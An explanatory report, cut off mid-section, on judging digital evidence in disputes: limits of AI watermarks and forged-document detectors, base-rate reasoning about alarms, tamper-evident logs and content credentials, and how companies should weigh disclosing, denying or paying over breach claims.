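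*Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that most people can't test a text for a watermark, because the AI companies keep the keys and detectors to themselves. A party to a lawsuit would probably need Anthropic's help to check a text for Claude's watermark. Finding no watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since another company's model may have written it.

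In 2024 the digital-forensics researcher Hany Farid suggested another way to trace images, as GovTech reported. Companies would store a hash or other fingerprint of every image they generate, and a court could ask each company whether it had generated a disputed image. An ordinary hash matches only an identical file, so tracing a screenshot would need a fingerprint that tolerates small changes. In 2024 OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* described tools for recognizing the output of the company's own generators, and it now links to a public verification tool. All these methods, like the signed credentials that some cameras and programs attach to files, depend on the maker of the device or generator taking part.

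### Tests on forged documents

*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on detecting fake receipts, invoices and similar papers. It used 27,000 fake document images, made with 13 AI methods and arranged into 17 tests. Each test had equal numbers of genuine and fake images, so guessing would score 50%. Nine existing detectors averaged between 50.6% and 70.2%. The researchers' own best detector, trained on photographed documents, averaged 85.3%.

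The averages hide large differences. This table compares the best existing detector, PROBE, with another called Effort and the researchers' own:

| How AI made or changed the document | PROBE | Effort | Researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.5 generated the whole image | 99.5% | 58.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 generated the whole image | 51.2% | 74.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit changed a photographed document | 81.8% | 57.2% | 97.3% |
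| Nano-Banana-2 changed a photographed document | 50.4% | 54.9% | 60.6% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit changed a born-digital document | 39.1% | 50.1% | 65.6% |
| Nano-Banana-2 changed a born-digital document | 36.1% | 24.5% | 50.0% |

The detector PROBE is nearly perfect on Seedream images but close to guessing on GPT-Image-2 images, where another detector, Effort, does better. An examiner seldom knows which generator a forger used, so they can't choose a detector to match. The detector with the best average can still do poorly on that generator.

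The last two rows cover born-digital documents, which were never photographed, such as an invoice that arrives as a PDF. A score below 50% means the detector flagged genuine documents more often than altered ones. These rows matter more than the averages for a business that receives most of its invoices electronically.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether AI-generated documents are harder to detect than other AI-generated pictures. They put 545 photographed documents and 545 ordinary photographs through the same generators, and set each detector to flag 5% of genuine images. The best detector, DDA, caught 73% of the AI versions of ordinary photographs but only 59% of those of documents. Much of a document is blank paper, which carries few traces of AI generation, and many detectors examine only a patch from the middle of the image. Choosing the patch with the most text raised the accuracy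 of their own detector by almost ten percentage points.

Small changes to numbers are also hard to detect. *AIForge-Doc* (2026) tested detectors on receipts and forms in which AI had altered numbers. It measured how often each detector gave a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector TruFor got 0.751, compared with 0.96 on an older set of forgeries. DocTamper, a detector designed for documents, got 0.563, compared with 0.98 on its own test set. GPT-4o, a general AI model from 2024, got 0.509.

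Compression makes detectors less accurate. Fu and colleagues cite earlier research in which many detectors fell to nearly 50% accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 95, a setting that causes little visible loss. Messaging apps often compress images more heavily. Screenshots are another problem, and Fu and colleagues' test set doesn't yet cover them.

Detectors for faked faces show a similar drop outside the laboratory. Scam AI collected 847 face swaps from eight tools in commercial use and reports that detectors scored more than 30 points lower on them than in academic tests (on a 100-point version of the same scale). The company sells detectors, so it benefits when other detectors look inadequate. None of these figures can be used as an error rate for voice recordings. That requires separate tests, preferably on audio with the same compression as the disputed call.

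There is some evidence that generators have limits too. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) found that publicly available models could imitate the look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic details. This is consistent with the results for receipts, because a passport has security features that an examiner can compare with a known standard, while a café receipt has almost none. The finding may soon be out of date. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025), a legal paper, describes generation and detection as a "cat-and-mouse game" in which forgers keep changing their methods to avoid detection.

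### How well people do

People judging by eye are not a reliable substitute for detection tools. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), members of the public judged real and AI-made images of the kind people submit as legal evidence. They missed 29.1% of the fake receipts, the lowest miss rate of any category, but they also called 51.3% of the real receipts fake. They were therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to call a receipt fake when it was fake as when it was real.

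Participants were too trusting of pictures of damaged electronics. They missed 43.1% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 31.2% of the real images. Their detection rate again varied greatly by generator, from 93.0% for images from Qwen-Image-Plus to 48.5% for those from Gemini-3-Pro.

Experience may help less than one would hope. In the loan study by Ren and colleagues, the experienced reviewers caught about one forgery in ten, all through mismatched numbers. In three of the 15 files they marked as suspicious, their only concern was something also present in the genuine original, such as zero balances on a brokerage statement. Specialists with forensic tools and more time might do better, but results from three loan reviewers can't show how much.

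### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose an employer runs a detector on 10,000 expense receipts. The detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine receipts, which is better than DDA managed on documents. The value of an alarm still depends on how many receipts are fake to begin with:

| | If 1% are fake | If 20% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake receipts | 100 | 2,000 |
| Fakes the detector flags | 90 | 1,800 |
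| Genuine receipts it flags | 495 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 82% |

The detector performs the same in both columns. It flags 90% of fake receipts and 5% of genuine ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 18. But if only one receipt in a hundred is fake, most alarms come from genuine receipts because there are so many more of them. If each of those receipts came from a different person and the employer disciplined everyone whose receipt was flagged, it would punish 495 honest employees along with 90 dishonest ones. With DDA's 59% detection rate, the share of correct alarms would fall to about 11% in the first column and 75% in the second.

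The employer can improve these odds by running the detector only on receipts that already look wrong, for example because the amount differs from the card statement. A larger share of those receipts will be fake, so a larger share of the alarms will be correct.

Nobody knows what share of court exhibits are fake. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That suggests challenges are still rare, but the survey counted judges rather than exhibits and missed any fake that nobody challenged. In October 2026, as a federal committee was considering new evidence rules, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish whether recordings are genuine. OpenAI said courts may have no reliable way to spot them. Given the document tests, the same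 concern is reasonable for invoices and receipts, especially when the generator is unknown.

### AI-made does not mean false

Someone can use AI on a document without changing what it says. An employee might use it to sharpen a blurred photograph of a receipt, or a supplier might have Claude correct the grammar of an accurate email. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* that Claude's watermark can appear in human writing that Claude has edited. According to Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, the watermark's strength will help indicate how much Claude contributed. Neither the watermark's presence nor its strength shows whether the email is accurate.

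A person can also type a false invoice by hand, and an AI detector that finds no AI in it will be correct. In the loan study, AI agents made the forgeries by editing real PDFs. An image detector would probably find little in them, because no image generator had generated the pages.

In a dispute over a receipt, investigators need to know whether someone changed the amount, the date or the buyer. AI detection helps answer that only if genuine receipts of the same kind would have no reason to contain AI edits. As more phones and office software apply AI automatically, fewer items will meet that condition.

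### What an expert can conclude from a score

A detector score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that an item is fake. Fu and colleagues calculated the threshold at which each detector would flag 5% of genuine document patches. For a detector called B-Free, the threshold was 0.779 on patches without text and 0.214 on patches dense with text, so a score of 0.5 would be flagged only on the text-dense patches.

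The expert also has to disclose every test, including those that found nothing. Someone who tests 25 parts of a page, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would get at least one false alarm on 72% of genuine pages if the results were independent. Results from overlapping parts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Trying several detectors and reporting only the highest score also raises the false-alarm rate.

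A good control is to run the detector on undisputed receipts from the same shop, preferably photographed with the same phone and sent through the same app. If it flags those too, its flag on the disputed receipt is weak evidence of fabrication. If it flags none of 20, the flag is stronger evidence, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%.

An expert with relevant test results can properly say, for example, "In tests on photographed receipts, this version of the tool flagged 90% of AI-altered receipts and 5% of genuine ones, so a flag is about 18 times as likely for an AI-altered receipt as for a genuine one." The expert should add which generators the tests covered and whether the disputed file has been compressed more than the test files. The court or employer judges from the other evidence how likely the receipt was to be fake before taking the tool's result into account.

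If the detector hasn't been tested on similar items, the expert shouldn't give a figure for how strong its alarm is as evidence. The alarm is then a reason to look for better evidence, such as the shop's own record of the sale. A low score doesn't authenticate the receipt, and if the detector misses four in ten altered documents, a low score is very weak evidence that the receipt is genuine.

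## Keeping records that can be proved genuine later

A shop's record of a sale can settle a dispute over a receipt, but only if the shop couldn't have rewritten it afterwards. Most companies can rewrite most of their own records. A company that wants outsiders to believe its records has to give up some of that ability before anyone knows which records will matter.

### A chain of three log entries

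Suppose the hotel's booking system logs every action in a hash chain. The software computes each entry's hash from its text and the previous entry's hash. Later, somebody changes the second entry to hide the size of an export. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters. Hashes from SHA-256, a common algorithm, have 64.

| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
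| 1 | 02:10, clerk 7 signs in | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:14, clerk 7 exports 9,000 bookings (changed to 9) | b40a | e582 |
| 3 | 02:31, clerk 7 signs out | 19d3 | 5f77 |

The third entry's text is unchanged, but its correct hash is now different because it depends on the second entry's hash. The same is true of every later entry. If the culprit changes only the text, a check fails at entry 2. If they also replace b40a with e582, the check fails at entry 3.

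An administrator can get around this by recomputing all the later hashes, which takes a computer very little time. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their own software, which screens genome-editing plans and logs its decisions. The chain exposes accidental damage and changes by people with limited access, but anyone who controls both the log and the checking can rewrite the log from any point. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. If entry 3 is removed, the log looks just like one that never had a third entry.

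The hotel can prevent both by giving the latest hash and the number of entries to someone it doesn't control. If that person holds "19d3, three entries", the rewritten chain fails because it ends in 5f77, and the shortened one fails because it has only two entries.

### Where to lodge the hash

One option is a timestamp authority, a service that signs a statement that it received a particular hash at a particular time. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) shows how to do this without revealing the document to the service. To guard against the service signing a false date, each certificate in the scheme includes details of the one before, so a back-dated document would have to fit into certificates that other customers already hold. A dishonest service could still invent a whole chain of certificates, but publishing the hashes makes that much harder. The company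 Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Surety's then-current hash in *The New York Times*.

A transparency log is a public list designed so that outsiders can detect any deletion or change. The best-known system, Certificate Transparency, covers the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. According to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), the log issues a signed promise to add each new certificate within a set time, and auditors can later detect a broken promise. They can also check that today's list still contains all of yesterday's. A company can record its own hashes in a similar public log, such as Rekor, which *QCIVET* (2026) suggests alongside timestamp authorities and public blockchains.

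Write-once storage blocks all changes and deletions until a date set in advance. It preserves the log itself, whereas a hash can show that a log is missing but can't restore it. The protection is weak if somebody at the company can shorten the period or close the account.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner compared several of these methods in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). They consider a hash chain in write-once storage enough for internal audits, a timestamp authority or transparency log suitable for parties that have agreed in advance on whom to trust, and a public blockchain worth using when the parties haven't agreed. In their tests, the blockchain cost only $2.30 for 100,000 log entries because they recorded one hash for every 100 entries.

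A Merkle tree combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole batch. To prove that one entry belongs to a batch of 1,024, a company needs to show only that entry and ten hashes, so the other 1,023 entries stay private.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) notes that the interval between hashes determines how much recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. If the hotel lodges a hash only at midnight, a person who takes over the system at 6 p.m. can rewrite 18 hours of entries. With hourly hashes, that person could rewrite less than an hour of entries. In the earlier example, the accounting firm's false Sunday logins would have failed a check if someone had added them on Monday and an outside party already held Sunday's hash.

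None of these methods ensures that an entry is true or that a log is complete. An intruder who controls the server can write false entries that then receive valid timestamps, and an event that nobody logged leaves no record to check. The system in *No Decision Without a Record* reduces the risk of unlogged actions by refusing to approve an action until it has stored the record, though a logging failure then delays the work.

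Haber and Stornetta similarly thought that a timestamp should generally count only as evidence that a document has not been back-dated. A dishonest company could write two contracts with different prices, timestamp both on the same day and later produce whichever one helps. A numbered register of contracts makes this harder, because the other side can ask to see the neighboring entries.

### How content credentials work

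A photograph of damaged goods may start on an employee's phone and pass through several programs before an insurer sees it. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to such files, known as content credentials. Its members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Sony. Suppose a warehouse employee photographs a crushed delivery with a Google Pixel 10:

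1. Google checks that the phone and its camera app are genuine, then issues a certificate for a signing key held in the phone's security chip. According to Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, this check does not identify the user.
2. When the employee takes the photo, the app writes statements about it, such as how the phone captured it. The app ties these to the image with a hash and signs the result. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the signed package a manifest.
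3. The phone adds a signed timestamp from a protected clock, even without a connection. This allows people to check the signature after the certificate expires.
4. If the employee brightens the picture in Google Photos, that program adds credentials describing the edit. A program that doesn't support the standard may drop the history or leave credentials that no longer match the image.
5. The insurer opens the file in a checking program, which recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones. It should also check whether the issuer has revoked (canceled) the certificate.

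Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove a picture's history, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The picture may look the same, but the insurer can no longer check what kind of device took it, when it was taken, or what anyone edited. A watermark can sometimes survive and link the picture to a stored copy of its history, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). It is simpler for the company to keep the original file and send it in a way that doesn't alter it.

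Apple took a different approach with Reference Image, which it announced in September 2026. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describes how the camera's sensor signs the raw data before any software processes it. At the user's request, Apple's servers check that signature, convert the data into a viewable picture and sign the picture with Apple's own key. The user can then compare this picture with the edited version. The phone deletes the signed raw data 30 days later, so a company that wants to keep it must save it before then.

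### Who offers signing in December 2026

Signing is now available on ordinary phones, but only on some models. For cameras, Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, gives the position on 2 December:

| Maker | What is available |
|---|---|
| Google | Credentials on every JPEG photo from the Pixel 10's camera app |
| Apple | Reference Image on iPhone 18 Pro models, if the user turns it on |
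| Sony | Paid signing of still images for individuals since 2 December; video for news organizations only |
| Leica | Signing built into several cameras |
| Canon | A system for news organizations since May 2026 |
| Nikon | Service suspended since September 2025 |
| Fujifilm, Panasonic | Support for the standard, but no product yet |

At launch, Apple (2026) did not offer Reference Image in China or let people in the EU take Reference Image photos. AI image generators also attach credentials, and Gregory lists OpenAI, Google and TikTok among the companies using the C2PA standard. These credentials help identify AI images only while they remain attached.

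### Documented failures

Nikon launched image signing on its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault eight days later. The photographer Adam Horshack, who had found the flaw, later made the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued so far, so honest photographers lost their proof as well. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the available verification programs did not check for revoked certificates by default and still accepted the camera's signatures, a problem Nikon could not fix.

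The problem persisted for months. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) dated the revocation to November 2025 and found that Adobe's checking program still reported the pug's signature as valid. Another program reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. The researchers also replaced the timestamp on a signed image without detection and changed the GPS location in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro. The phone leaves the location unsigned so that users can remove it for privacy. They concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence.

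Credentials seem weak as the only evidence, but they can still support other evidence. An insurer could compare a signed photo with the delivery record and the driver's account, and would have good reason to ask questions if the dates differed. The insurer should also record which program it used to check the credentials and whether that program looked for revocation.

Phones have failed too. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) showed that a compromised Android phone could sign an AI image as a real Pixel photograph, even though Google's camera app had C2PA's highest security rating. Apple's sensor-level signing should be harder to defeat, but it is new. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks can detect a photograph of a screen. Sony's cameras measure depth to detect this, but they can't always reach a result.

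### What a valid or missing signature proves

Like any digital signature, a valid content credential shows which key signed a file and that the signed parts have not changed since. It does not show that the content was true. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that its reports do not verify "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true". If the warehouse employee crushes the box by kicking it and then photographs it, the photo will still pass every check.

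"Who signed" can also be less informative than it sounds. A Pixel's certificate points to a genuine phone, not to a named employee.

A missing signature is currently almost no evidence that a photo is fake. If 2% of genuine photos and no fakes carried valid camera credentials, 98% of genuine photos and all fakes would be unsigned, so a fake would be only 1.02 times as likely as a genuine photo to lack a signature. If 90% of genuine photos carried credentials, a fake would be 10 times as likely to lack a signature.

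A company can make a missing signature a reason to investigate by routinely signing its own files. If its inspection app has signed every photo since January, an unsigned photo supposedly taken with the app in March needs an explanation. The company still has to rule out ordinary causes, such as an employee sending the photo through a messaging app that removed the signature.

### How long to keep records

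The hotel's 90 days of logs are too few for a slow intrusion. In Mandiant's espionage cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, so in more than half of them a company with 90 days of logs would have lost the first entries by the time it discovered the intrusion. A year is a more sensible starting point for sign-in and export logs, if privacy law permits it.

Golaszewski and colleagues cite US rules that require election records to be kept for 22 months, certain financial records for 25 months and political advertisements for two years. Some content credentials stop passing validation sooner. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot program passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

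The company should therefore check a signed file when it arrives and store the result, the certificates and the timestamp with it. It should timestamp the whole package again before the certificates expire or the algorithms become unsafe. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced this December make it more likely that the algorithms will become unsafe.

### What it costs in privacy

Keeping more records gives a thief more to steal, and detailed logs let an employer watch its staff closely. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who can read them and keeping only the evidence an investigation would need.

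Removing an entry breaks a hash chain, which makes it hard to delete personal data stored in one. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by chaining only hashes and a few basic details, and storing the encrypted contents separately. The hotel can then delete a guest's data and leave the chain intact. It should add a long random value before hashing anything easy to guess, such as a birth date, and delete that value along with the data. Otherwise someone could recover the date by trying every possibility.

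Each log entry in the system also has its own decryption key, so a company can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand. But if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, every entry in that batch becomes readable.

Signing photographs can also expose who took them. If a phone signs all its pictures with the same key, anyone can link a worker's anonymous photo of a safety hazard to a holiday photo posted under the worker's name. Google avoids this by using each key for only one image. Apple puts the same signature on everyone's reference images, and *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's argument that people shouldn't have to give up anonymity to prove a photo authentic. This protection also means that the signature can't settle who took the picture.

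### Who can afford proof

Brinsa (2026) argues in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that if courts can no longer judge a file by examining it, they will rely on the record of its history. That record usually belongs to someone, which favors the party that owns the systems that keep it. In the warehouse case, the employer may have timestamped logs, a records manager and a forensic firm on call, while the worker has screenshots from an old phone.

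Equipment accounts for a modest part of the gap. Sony charges $24.99 a year for signing, and a plan with 30 reports a month brings the total to about $121, not including the camera. The cheapest iPhone that can make reference images costs $1,199. Hashes and timestamps cost almost nothing, but someone has to set them up beforehand, and a worker who suddenly receives a threat will have had no reason to do so.

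A reasonable reply is that tamper-evident records also constrain the company that keeps them. If the employer's messaging system had preserved the supervisor's texts in write-once storage, nobody could have quietly deleted them, and the worker's lawyer could ask for them. This helps only if the supervisor sent the threat through the employer's system and the employer has to hand over the records. The objection is strongest where a judge or insurer treats unsigned items as suspicious, because people without the newest devices would then lose for reasons unrelated to their honesty.

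### Where a mid-sized company should start

For a company with a few hundred employees and a small IT team, a sensible order is:

1. Copy sign-in, administrator, database-export and payment logs to write-once storage under a separate account. Keep them for a year, and synchronize the clocks on all servers.
2. Keep originals of important emails, photos and contracts, including version histories. Suspend routine deletion as soon as a dispute looks likely.
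3. Lodge a hash of each day's logs and new contracts with an outside timestamp authority, more often for payments. A qualified person can later certify matching hashes for a US court.
4. Require suppliers that hold customer data to keep comparable logs and to produce them on request. The hotel could trace its leak because the travel agency still had the record of the export on 2 April.
5. Once a year, ask somebody outside the IT team to pick an old record and prove that it hasn't changed. Missing certificates and unreadable backups are much cheaper to discover then than during a lawsuit.
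6. Buy signing cameras or phones only for staff who regularly photograph damage, deliveries or repairs, and keep the original files.

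## Deciding whether to pay, disclose or deny

Good logs help a company test a breach claim faster, but it often has to respond before it knows whether the claim is true. Reporters want a comment, the extortionist has set a deadline, and the law may impose others. If the company responds too soon, it could alarm customers about a fabricated theft or deny a real one.

### When the legal clocks start

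None of the rules in this table requires a company to report a breach claim merely because someone has made one:

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Does an unverified claim start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 72 hours, where feasible | The company becomes aware of a breach of personal data | No, but the company must investigate promptly |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days | The company decides that an incident is material | No, but the company can't put off the decision |
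| New York financial regulator, incidents | 72 hours | The company determines that a reportable incident has occurred | No |
| New York financial regulator, payments | 24 hours, with written reasons within 30 days | The company makes an extortion payment | Only if the company pays |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (not yet in force) | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | The company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, or pays | Not without a reasonable belief that it is true |

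Under the GDPR, the deadline for reporting a breach runs from when a company becomes "aware" of it. According to *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, this happens once the company has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. After a tip from a journalist or a member of the public, the company may first investigate for a short period. If it ignores the tip and the breach turns out to be real, regulators can treat the delay as a failure to notify, with a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. They can also impose a separate penalty for poor security.

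In the EDPB's ransom example, the company becomes aware when it checks its systems and confirms the attack. The hotel's position is less clear because its own systems showed no intrusion. But the EDPB also says a company is aware as soon as an outsider shows it clear evidence of having received a customer's data. By that reasoning, the hotel was arguably aware at 14:00 on Monday, when 431 rows matched its guests' birth dates and card digits. If the GDPR applies to the hotel, a cautious lawyer would count the 72 hours from then, not from the travel agency's call on Tuesday.

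The EDPB accepts approximate numbers in the first notice and lets the company supply details later. It also says there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. A company needn't notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but it must notify both the regulator and the people affected if the risk is high.

These rules may loosen, but no obligation has changed yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that EU governments had agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. The position would extend deadlines and revisit which breaches companies have to report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

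In the US, a listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident, roughly one that would matter to a reasonable investor, under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the company has four business days to file after deciding that the incident is material. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the form, says the company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. If some facts are still missing, the company files without them and amends the form later.

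If a breach claim is fabricated and no incident occurred, the company has nothing to report under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. It may still want to make a voluntary statement if the rumor is moving its share price. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that companies increasingly use Item 8.01 of the form for incidents that are not material. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists responses to a petition to abolish Item 1.05, but Morrison Foerster's article, republished in February 2026, still treats the requirement as in force.

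New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies. Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, written for insurance agents, says these companies must report an incident if they also have to report it to another government body, if it is likely to materially harm normal operations, or if it involves ransomware in a material part of their systems. Incidents at a supplier count if they affect the company. An invented breach meets none of these tests. Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally* advises companies to record when they determined that an incident had occurred, because the reporting deadline runs from then.

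The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) introduced the payment rule. According to Mondaq's *NYDFS Expands Cybersecurity Regulations*, a company that pays must explain in writing why payment was necessary and what alternatives it considered. A company that never checked whether the data existed would have trouble explaining why payment was necessary.

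Some organizations may have to report a ransom demand even if no incident has occurred. New York school districts must report incidents, "including any demands for ransom payment", within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, according to NYSSBA's *New state reporting requirements on cybersecurity incidents in effect* (2025). It is unclear whether this covers a demand without an actual incident, so a district would be safer reporting it.

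The US cybersecurity agency CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finalizing CIRCIA, the incident-reporting rule for critical infrastructure named after the act that requires it. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, though other organizations can do so voluntarily.

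### Denying a real theft

AT&T disputed a dataset for more than two and a half years. In August 2021 ShinyHunters auctioned what it called an AT&T database of more than 70 million people, with bids starting at $200,000. TechRadar's *AT&T denies leaked data of 70 million people is from its systems* quotes the company's reply that the information did not appear to have come from its systems.

A year later the consultancy Hold Security found a file with details of nearly 23 million Americans, probably from the same source. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) described several signs that these people were AT&T customers. Of the 293 email addresses with a tag after a plus sign, 232 named an AT&T service in the tag. Almost all the records that listed a state came from the 21 states where AT&T sold internet access. One of Hold Security's analysts, an AT&T customer, found her surname misspelled exactly as it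 was on her bills. AT&T again said the data did not appear to have come from its systems, and suggested it was from an earlier incident at another company.

Somebody published the dataset in March 2024. On 30 March, AT&T (2024) said the dataset contained "AT&T data-specific fields" and affected about 7.6 million current and 65.4 million former account holders. The company still didn't know whether those fields came from its own systems or a supplier's, and it had no evidence of an intrusion. Its earlier statements about its systems may therefore have been literally true, but customers couldn't learn from them whether their data had leaked, which is what they needed to know.

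AT&T also reset millions of account passcodes that month, after TechCrunch warned that someone could use the leaked passcodes to get into accounts. *More than two years after a breach, AT&T resets account passcodes* (Dissent, 2024) quotes a report that a researcher had found the passcodes' encryption easy to break. AT&T may not have known that passcodes had leaked, because Hold Security's file contained no passwords. But if it had accepted in 2022 that the people in the file were its customers, it would have had good reason to reset their passcodes anyway.

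It is harder to show that the denial cost AT&T money. A judge gave final approval to a $177 million settlement on 2 October 2026, but that settlement also covers a separate theft of call records, according to AARP's *AT&T Customers Could Get $5K in $177M Settlement*. Daily Voice's *AT&T's $177M Data Breach Settlement Approved* (2026) puts the share for the disputed dataset at $149 million, or about $2 for each person affected. AT&T denies responsibility. T-Mobile, which acknowledged a breach that came to light three days before the AT&T auction, agreed in 2022 to pay $350 million for 40 million people, or nearly $9 each. The cases differ in many ways, but they don't support a general rule that companies pay more in court for denying a breach.

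Oracle's 2025 denial lasted only weeks. A seller called rose87168, who had first hoped to extort $20 million from the company, offered data said to come from more than 140,000 Oracle Cloud customer accounts. Oracle said, "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud." The seller then released more evidence, including 10,000 customer records and a long video that seemed to come from an internal Oracle meeting. Several customers confirmed that their data was in the leak, and Oracle began privately telling customers about a breach, according to SecurityWeek's *Oracle Confirms Cloud Hack*.

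In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Oracle says "obsolete servers" hacked, denies cloud breach*, Oracle later wrote that a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers" that were never part of OCI, its current cloud platform. It maintained that the hacker had not reached any customer data. The researcher Kevin Beaumont suspected that the original denial relied on a product name, because Oracle calls its older service Oracle Classic. Oracle also told customers that the data was old, but Techzine's *Oracle confirms data breach via outdated servers, denies breach of cloud* reports that the seller shared records from late 2024 and later posted some from 2025.

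It is unclear how much business Oracle lost because of the denial. The risk to its customers was more obvious, because anyone who believed the first statement had no reason to change their passwords. Customers also told Beaumont that Oracle had notified them only verbally, which would have left them without a document to show their own regulators.

### Announcing a theft that never happened

A false alarm costs money too, though companies seldom publish the amount. A company may pay for outside investigators and extra call-center staff, and lose orders from customers who no longer trust it. Business partners may cut their connections, and the share price may fall. If the company later withdraws its announcement of a breach, some customers will never see the correction, and others may ignore its next warning.

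Most of this damage comes from announcing a breach rather than investigating one. A company can search its logs and replace exposed passwords without saying that anyone broke in. These steps are worth taking early because they help if the claim is true and waste fairly little if it is false. AT&T could have reset passcodes while still disputing where the data came from.

### What a payment buys

When a gang encrypts a company's files and sells it the key, the company can at least check that the key works. It can't check a promise to delete stolen data, because the gang can keep a copy. If the company pays and the data never existed, there was nothing to delete, and the gang has learned that the company is willing to pay.

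Proof that the sender holds the data makes a bluff less likely, but it can't show that the sender has the only copy. If the records came from an old leak, other criminals probably have them already.

Paying an extortionist may also violate sanctions law. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces bans on paying listed people and groups, and it can impose civil penalties even if the payer didn't know the recipient was listed. An anonymous extortionist is hard to check against a list, and a familiar gang name is weak evidence of identity because impostors use those names too. The ban applies whether or not the breach was real. A company should therefore take legal advice before paying and keep a record of how it tried to identify the recipient.

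### A worked decision

Suppose an online retailer receives a demand for $300,000. As in the earlier example, a clean search of its logs has lowered the probability of a real theft to about 17%. Its managers make these estimates, all invented for this example:

- If the claim is fabricated, a flat denial costs $0.1 million and a public statement that the retailer is investigating costs $0.6 million.
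- If the theft is real, it costs $4 million if the retailer is open from the start and $9 million if it begins with a denial.
- Of the $4 million, $1.5 million is the expected harm from publication of the data. Paying would halve that.

| Choice | Cost if fabricated (83%) | Cost if real (17%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the breach | $0.1m | $9m | $1.61m |
| Say what is known, refuse to pay | $0.6m | $4m | $1.18m |
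| Say what is known and pay | $0.9m | $3.55m | $1.35m |

On these figures, the retailer should be open and refuse to pay. Denial becomes cheaper only if the probability of a real theft falls below about 9%. The better logs in the earlier example lowered that probability to just under 5%, which would be enough.

The choice also depends on the $9 million estimate, which is the hardest to support with evidence. If an early denial raised the cost of a real theft to only $5 million, denial would be the cheapest option at any probability below 33%, including the retailer's 17%. That calculation leaves out the customers' losses, which are a good reason not to deny a theft that may be real.

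Paying saves $0.75 million if the theft is real, so a $300,000 payment is worthwhile only if the probability of a real theft is above 40%. With a demand for $32,500, as in the phantom incident scam, the threshold drops to about 4%. Both thresholds assume that payment halves the harm. If the records are already on sale elsewhere, even a small payment prevents almost none of it. The calculation also leaves out sanctions and the chance of a second demand.

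### Wording that stays true

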